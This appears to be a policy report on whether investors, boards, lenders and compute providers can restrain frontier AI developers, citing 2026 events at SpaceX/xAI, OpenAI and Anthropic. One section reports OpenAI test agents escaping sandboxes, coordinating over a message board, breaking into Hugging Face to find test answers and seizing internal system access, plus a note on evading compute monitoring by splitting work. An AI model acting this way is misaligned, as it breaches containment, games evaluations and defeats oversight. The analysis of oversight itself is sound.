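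Tully found that the prospectus, published a week later, contained every provision the pension officials had criticised. He also quotes a securities lawyer, Joseph Lucoski, who said that stock exchanges would never accept such terms from a small company but were accepting them here "because it's Musk, and the biggest IPO ever". Exchanges are gatekeepers too, because they can refuse to list a company, but they compete for listings, and SpaceX's was the largest on offer.

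The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, raised another objection on June 9. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years. It also warned that SpaceX's timetable for letting earlier shareholders sell would weaken buyers' right to sue over a misleading prospectus. Only people who can trace their shares to the prospectus have that right, and tracing becomes practically impossible once older shares are on the market. SpaceX's timetable allowed earlier shareholders to start selling within two or three months. The council added that it did not doubt SpaceX's ability to attract capital.

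The pension officials asked for changes to shareholders' rights and made no request about the safety of xAI's models. But those rights affect safety, because if public shareholders cannot outvote Musk, sue easily or replace the board, they have little chance of restraining xAI after buying shares. They would have to refuse to invest in the first place.

The pension funds could not easily refuse either. Much of their money tracks stock-market indexes, so it is invested in whatever companies those indexes include. Levine and colleagues thought SpaceX was so large that the main indexes were almost certain to include it, which would make it "an unavoidable holding". Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar complaint on behalf of ordinary savers when she asked the SEC to delay the listing, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). So the investors with the best reasons to worry about damage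 to the wider economy were among those least able to avoid buying the shares.

### Were investors just buying rockets?

SpaceX went ahead with its IPO on June 12. It sold about 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised about $75 billion, more than any previous IPO. Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reported that the price rose 19% on the first day, to $160.95. SpaceX announced that the banks also used their option to buy extra shares, which would have raised about $11 billion more at the offer price.

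Reports of the demand differ, partly because orders were still coming in. A week before the listing, Reuters' *SpaceX IPO Already Two Times Oversubscribed* (2026) put it at about $150 billion. On the day of the listing, Lipschultz, Kniazhevich and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX’s Record IPO Is Said to Draw Over $350 Billion in Demand*, reported more than $350 billion, including more than $250 billion from institutions. If the $350 billion figure is right, SpaceX could have lost nearly four-fifths of its orders and still sold every share. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

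An American pension fund that refused on principle to buy SpaceX shares would have left more for other large buyers. The state investment funds of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026).

Before the listing, Fortune (2026) calculated that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds to buying radio spectrum and repaying debts, which left less than $18 billion for expanding in AI. The listing therefore gave xAI less new money than the headline figure, but it also helped repay earlier xAI investors who held some of the debt.

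Many buyers may have cared little about xAI. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, brought in only $3.2 billion of the company's $18.67 billion of revenue in 2025 and made an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion. Someone who admired the rockets and Starlink could have bought the shares even if they saw Grok as a costly distraction. Buyers also had three weeks to read about the investigations and lawsuits, and may have paid less because of them. If so, they weighed the risk, as markets are supposed to, and decided that the rest of the company was worth it.

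But SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on AI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its businesses could compete for a market worth $28.5 trillion, and attributed 93% of that to AI. The offer price valued SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, although Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought it was worth $780 billion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) explains the high price more by expected growth and loyalty to Musk than by the existing business. It is hard to see how buyers could have paid so much without expecting a lot from AI.

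They may not have expected it to come from Grok, though. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres, almost five times what the AI unit earned in 2025. A buyer could reasonably have seen SpaceX's AI business as a landlord to a more careful developer. The May letter itself complained that the deal made it unclear whether xAI still meant to compete at the frontier.

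The share price alone cannot show how much buyers deducted for xAI's safety record. Even the right deduction would have covered only SpaceX's own potential losses, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, still raised the money. The listing is therefore fairly strong evidence that public investors will fund a company with a poor safety record when it appeals to them in other ways. It is weaker evidence about a careless developer without a rocket business or a famous founder, or one that needs money after a boom has ended.

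### Investors who own both rivals

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing two direct competitors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported in February that the need for huge sums was ending this custom. In June, WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* counted about 90 investors with money in both companies, making up 42% of OpenAI's investors and about a third of Anthropic's. According to Herald Business, at least 95 investors had backed both by September, and more than 30 also held stakes in SpaceX.

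Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and have signed large contracts to supply them with cloud computing or chips, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Amazon alone has invested $33 billion in the two. If one of these four refused to deal with a reckless developer, the developer would lose an investor and a supplier. But each has two financial reasons not to refuse.

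Owning both rivals could make an investor more careful. If an accident at one company led governments to restrict the whole industry, the investor would lose money on both. The investor also gains less when one company takes customers from the other by cutting corners. But an investor with 1% of each company has little power to slow either down. And all 95 investors have bet on the same AI boom, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

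Investors can be choosy about price. *Anthropic’s rise is giving some OpenAI investors second thoughts* reports that some of OpenAI's backers had doubts about its latest funding round in April 2026. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the round made sense only if OpenAI could go public at $1.2 trillion or more. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation looked cheap beside that. These investors were comparing likely profits. Refusals over safety would be harder to detect, because an investor who turns a company down doesn't have to explain why.

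Anthropic filed a confidential prospectus for a stock market listing on June 1, and OpenAI had also filed paperwork by the middle of the month. Analysts thought then that both might list in the autumn. A listing would oblige each company to publish its risks in a document it could be sued over, and SOC has urged the SEC to vet both thoroughly. Listing would also let index funds and millions of small savers invest, so any one investor's refusal would matter even less than it does now.

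### Lenders and insurers

Lenders have some advantages over shareholders as gatekeepers. They get no share of the profits if a gamble succeeds, so they have less reason to welcome one, and they can write conditions into a loan. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. Its loan agreements restrict how it raises capital, along with other financial and operational matters, and its lenders can demand early repayment if it breaks the terms. This gives them much more power over SpaceX than its public shareholders have. A lender could use such terms to require outside testing of AI models before release, but lenders mainly want repayment, and a developer can harm a great many people and still repay its loans on time.

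Insurers could refuse to cover a reckless developer, but only a developer that needed the cover would have to change its behaviour. SpaceX, a frontier AI developer, told investors that it carries less insurance than many other companies and has none for some risks. It does not insure its satellites in orbit, and it relies on its own funds for losses from cyberattacks and other failures of its computer systems. Because SpaceX can operate while bearing many of its own risks, an insurer that turned it away might not slow it down. The compulsory liability insurance that AI Frontiers proposes would give insurers more power, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate.

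## Can a company's own board stop it?

Directors have more direct power over an AI developer than investors or insurers do, and they can use it before anyone outside knows that a dangerous model exists. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave the board.

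### OpenAI's directors dismiss Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it, and investors could not vote on who sat on the board. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but did not have a seat.

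On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They gave no examples in public, and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

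The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but investors pressed them to take him back, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had come to regret his vote, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

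Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board had the formal power to fire Altman, but it could not keep him out after doing so. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to much of its technology, so by hiring OpenAI's staff it could have rebuilt most of the company internally, leaving the directors in charge of an organisation with hardly any researchers. Republican officials faced a similar problem in 2016. Their rules panel could legally have freed the convention delegates to vote for someone else, but it would have faced a revolt by Trump's voters.

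The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not over concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its work. Nobody knows how the staff would have reacted if the board had stopped one dangerous model and explained why. Employees might well accept a two-month product delay more readily than the loss of a popular boss.

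More evidence came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Most of the evidence in his 52-page memo to the outside directors came from one colleague, the technology chief Mira Murati. Toner has separately said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. These directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had trouble finding out what he was doing.

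### What OpenAI promised in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. To do this, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from both offices. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some control over it.

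Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions and can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get. Delaware's terms are much the same.

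This committee screens the company's conduct, so it can hold back a model without dismissing anyone. It also has outside support that the directors lacked in 2023. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to court. But a court can't force researchers to stay at a company whose decisions they dislike.

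*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement but found several weaknesses. The foundation and the company had the same board members, except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. To replace the company's directors, most of the foundation's board would have to vote to remove themselves.

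Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation received 26% of the shares. If voting power is proportional to ownership, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds without the foundation's support. The foundation would then choose the replacements, so shareholders are unlikely to take control of the board against its wishes.

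Money is probably a bigger problem. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The rule about considering only the mission forbids directors from taking this gain into account, but it would be very hard to prove that a director who approved a risky release had been thinking about the share price.

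The best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is a better record than the 2023 board's, because the committee refused something and the refusal held. But the testimony doesn't establish which models were delayed or for how long, and a company may accept a short delay much more easily than a ban on its most profitable product.

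### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep agents away from the internet and from each other. Staff had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped the sandboxes, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

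Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated in this way and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI found no effect on customer data. The table combines Not For Private Gain's report with OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

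| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity continues | OpenAI's responders link it to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service | Security staff start repairs, and testing resumes |
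| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them, and reports the attack publicly on July 16 |
| July 19–21 | Agents gain further access to OpenAI's systems | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover its part in the attack, which it then discloses |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did discover the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack.

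OpenAI therefore had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in. It admits that the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the agents' message board, and that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

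The company had the information, and a board could in principle have asked for it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether the committee knew. OpenAI's August account describes which teams noticed what, but does not mention the committee. The company's July statement describes the committee's role after the attack, which was to oversee the review of the incident and receive regular briefings on the new controls.

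The committee may also have been checking models at the wrong stage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main cause was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A power to halt releases would not have stopped that model, because nobody would have asked for permission to release it. The committee's wider authority also covers model development, so it could probably have demanded safer testing, but only if it had learned that the tests were unsafe.

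### Who decided to pause?

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to the abilities of Astra, a new model that was not involved in that incident. On August 7, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

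The announcement says only that "we" slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the changes to reporters. The largest run restarted on August 28.

A second pause followed in September. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached a chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped that run and "subsequently decided to pause" other training and testing of its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1.

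Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the September decision became public hours after OpenAI admitted it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. By then, politicians and experts were putting heavy pressure on the company, which may have influenced its decision to stop.

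Neither announcement identifies who made the decision, but management probably did. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. If the pauses followed this procedure, the committee may have reviewed them without ordering them.

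The pauses are evidence that OpenAI's managers will stop work, at considerable cost, after a serious scare. That counts against calling them reckless. But a gatekeeper matters most when managers want to go ahead, and in August and September they apparently did not want to.

OpenAI has since proposed a procedure that could help directors oversee training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part-time directors cannot watch thousands of agents, but they can read such a document, ask an expert to look for flaws in it and refuse to let training continue if the argument is weak.

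### A part-time committee

The committee had four members when SecurityWeek published an interview with Kolter soon after the 2025 agreements. He said its job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health. None of the four works on it full-time. The foundation is entitled to free staff and resources from the company, but by September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that any of the foundation's staff were helping the committee oversee the company. The foundation had not appointed a chief executive either.

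Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave critics another reason to worry when he testified in the Musk trial. Asked whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been dismissing the committee's oversight, but that is an odd description of a body that is supposed to be able to stop the company.

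The committee therefore has to rely on the company's own safety staff, and it isn't clear how strong that staff is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

Not For Private Gain also counted six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. The 2025 agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only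 director who works for OpenAI, so the board meets a narrow definition of independence.

Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's two delays. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on putting the mission first in safety decisions. It also complained that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the powers the committee had gained under the agreements.

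One of the complaints has since become much weaker. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and in September it still did not have one. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under control, to its board and to the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano can judge technical claims for himself, which should make the committee harder to mislead, and he owes no duty to the company's shareholders. But he too has another job, advising the US government's AI testing centre.

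### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders with no financial interest in the company the power to choose most of its directors. They are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group who hold a special class of stock created to let them elect directors. By 2026 they had chosen four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees also select their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he went to work for the government.

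This avoids OpenAI's problem of having nearly the same people on two boards. But the Trust can't itself halt a model. It has to elect directors who are willing to do so, and those directors also have duties to Anthropic's shareholders. If the directors approve a release the trustees think is reckless, the trustees may have to replace them, and the model could be out before they do.

Shareholders can reportedly remove the Trust's power if 85% of the votes support it, so anyone who controls more than 15% can protect the Trust. This rule would make the Trust secure if a large group of shareholders valued it for its own sake. If the founders and staff held the deciding 15%, though, the Trust would depend on their support and might lose it in a serious dispute with the founders, just when it needed protection. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought in many new owners, and the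 strength of the 85% rule now depends on how many votes they have and whether they use them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that the Trust might have been expected to defend. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, had bound it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The new version replaced this with a looser commitment, and Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Under the previous version, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust. The trustees therefore either agreed with the change or failed to prevent it.

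They may have had good reasons to agree, since the Trust exists to serve the public, not to preserve a particular policy. But the episode shows that a company's promise is a weak safeguard if its own board can rewrite it when it starts to constrain the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considered its commitment to safe scaling unchanged. Anthropic held that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

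Three months later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI companies had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself more time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company was willing to wait longer if necessary. Anthropic had been publicly listed for less than two weeks, so its managers were evidently prepared to give new shareholders unwelcome news.

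*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, which begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the Trust. As with OpenAI's pauses, there is no sign that anyone forced the managers to act. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models and would use its computers for other work in the meantime. Amodei described the pause as a deliberate step to meet a higher standard and said no safety incident had prompted it.

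People disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's promises, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he expected full automation of that research to come about two weeks later.

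Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. The Trust would matter most if its directors reached that conclusion and he disagreed. No such disagreement has become public, so nobody knows whether four directors could stop Anthropic against its founders' wishes, or whether most of the staff would threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did.

### Why boards are still worth having

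Despite this record, directors can ask about and halt internal work that outside gatekeepers cannot see. From late May until mid-July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI, including its investors, could have known that its agents were escaping their sandboxes. A regulator that approved releases would not have examined a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's directors were entitled to ask about the tests, and a well-informed committee could have stopped them weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

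A board's mistakes are also easier to correct than a government's. If directors wrongly halt a test, they can restart it the next week without going to court or changing a law, and the company's reputation does not suffer. They should therefore be willing to act on weaker evidence than a government would need. Kolter's testimony suggests that even asking questions can slow a release.

But directors cannot handle emergencies themselves. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and a part-time committee might have taken that long to arrange a meeting. OpenAI's new rules assign the response to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Directors are better placed to insist on such rules and to check that managers do not quietly relax them when a product is late.

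To do that, they need people who report to them and not to the chief executive. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish how its committee hears about incidents, what staff the committee has and when it has used its powers. Some of this would take little effort. If an employee who saw the agents' messages in May had been required to tell the committee, at least one body with the power to intervene would have known about them.

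### Companies that their founders control

These advantages mostly disappear when the founder controls the votes. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, although neither is its chief executive.

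Directors can question a founder who holds a majority of the shareholder votes, and he may listen. They can also vote against him, but he can replace them, so they can block a decision only as long as he lets them.

Founder control can also help safety. A careful founder can delay a profitable model without fearing that investors will remove him, whereas Altman and Amodei answer to boards that might one day want them to go faster. But the public then depends on the founder's judgement, and on his not changing his mind. If he is reckless, his employees may have more power over him than his directors do. OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and staff at a founder-controlled company could use the same threat to make the founder slow down.

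## Can chip makers and cloud companies refuse computing power?

Elon Musk can outvote every other shareholder in SpaceX, but he still needs chips to train a frontier model. Training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, wired together to work on it for weeks. Nvidia designs most of these chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's and many that Google designs for itself.

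A few companies also own most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

This makes compute look like the strongest of the four gates. A developer that loses one investor can raise the same money from another, but one that loses a data centre must find another with enough chips and electricity, and there may be none free. Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold in a year, but in early 2026 it was growing at an eightyfold rate. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the company ran so short of compute that it limited customers' use of its models.

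Chip makers and cloud companies can both refuse to supply a developer with computing power. A cloud company can also cut off an existing customer at any time, while a chip maker such as Nvidia can't take back chips it has already delivered.

### Two plans to make cloud companies check their customers

US export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but let them rent the same chips online, and American cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the government require these cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under "know your customer" rules.

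The scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total calculations, set high enough to exclude ordinary customers and adjusted as training became more efficient. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The government could then order providers to deny those customers access. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to China, because Chinese customers would build their own capacity or rent elsewhere, and the US government could no longer monitor them.

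*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. For example, a provider might withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Under both plans, providers would mainly carry out the government's decisions. Heim and colleagues did suggest that a provider could write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law, but they gave providers no method for deciding which developers were reckless.

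President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule under it in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the department to cover American customers too, since an American developer could also be dangerous. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training, but the department could still have gone ahead with the identity checks, which also rested on a 2021 order.

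### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they already collected a lot of useful information, mostly to bill customers and keep the machines running.

| What the provider can look at | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, places and times of login | Who the customer is | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
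| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | How much computing the customer actually did | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the model is and what it learned from | Providers normally cannot look |

A cloud provider can work out from the bill alone the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer could have done at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, so the provider would have grounds to ask questions. If its records showed the chips working at 40% of their capacity, the real total would be about 6 × 10²⁵, which is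 below the reporting threshold.

It is harder to tell what the calculations were for. Large training runs have a recognisable pattern, in which thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular ways and send little to the outside world. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such patterns distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had produced most of the examples themselves, on tidy, uniform systems.

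Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider has 1,000 large customers and ten of them are training frontier models, software that is right 95% of the time will catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 50 of the others. Only about one in six flagged customers would be training a frontier model. A provider could investigate 60 customers, but it would annoy most of them, and a customer with something to hide would try not to look like a frontier developer. It might divide the work among several providers, as criminals divide bank deposits to avoid triggering a report, and providers could catch that only by comparing records.

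A provider can measure how much computing a developer does, but not how careful the developer is. Without seeing the developer's code, it cannot confirm that a particular safety test was run, let alone read the result or find out who objected. Special hardware may one day let developers prove such things without revealing their secrets. A provider watching electricity use and chip-hours would probably have noticed nothing odd when OpenAI's agents were leaving their sandboxes in the summer of 2026.

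### Developers that own their data centres

Some developers have no outside provider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owned most of it |
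|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 996,000 | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | xAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic used just under half of this compute. The rest went to developers that ran mostly on their own company's chips. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. By September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, and Epoch AI put its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet had reached 1.9 gigawatts nine months earlier.

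So cloud companies have the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which got two of the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and little or none over xAI, which failed. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and wanted their rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, so that none could escape by calling its training internal use. But those companies would be checking themselves, so they would hardly be acting as gatekeepers.

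Chip makers can still refuse xAI and Meta, which both need new chips to keep up. Google is harder to refuse. It holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three-quarters of that share to chips Google designed itself. Google could continue its frontier training even if Nvidia stopped selling to it. TSMC could disrupt that training far more, but a foreign manufacturer is badly placed to judge a Californian developer's safety procedures.

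Anthropic is also trying to rely less on rival cloud companies. Its October 2026 prospectus describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which other companies will provide and manage the buildings and power, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the five-year leases come to $125.2 billion before interest. These suppliers could still refuse to serve Anthropic, at least when the leases run out. But they would know less about AI than Amazon or Google does, and would have even less reason to ask how Anthropic trains its models.

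### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic told investors that these companies might put their own need for chips first, and might learn things about its business that would help them compete. Their finances make it unlikely that they would refuse Anthropic compute over safety, so it did not need to list that as a risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $389.9 billion that Anthropic has promised to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

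Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as cloud spending. When Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Microsoft turned Anthropic away, it would lose those sales and damage its own investment.

Suppliers could in principle use their shares to ask for more caution. But Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the owners of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners", so a supplier probably has more influence through its contracts.

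Nvidia sells to almost everyone and has invested in several companies that buy from its customers. In June 2026 the AI start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute until 2029. Nvidia had sold SpaceX the chips and had also invested in Reflection (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). According to Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's disclosures, four or five buyers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Refusing to supply one of them would cost Nvidia roughly a tenth of that revenue, and the buyer might then design its own chips, as Google did.

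### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

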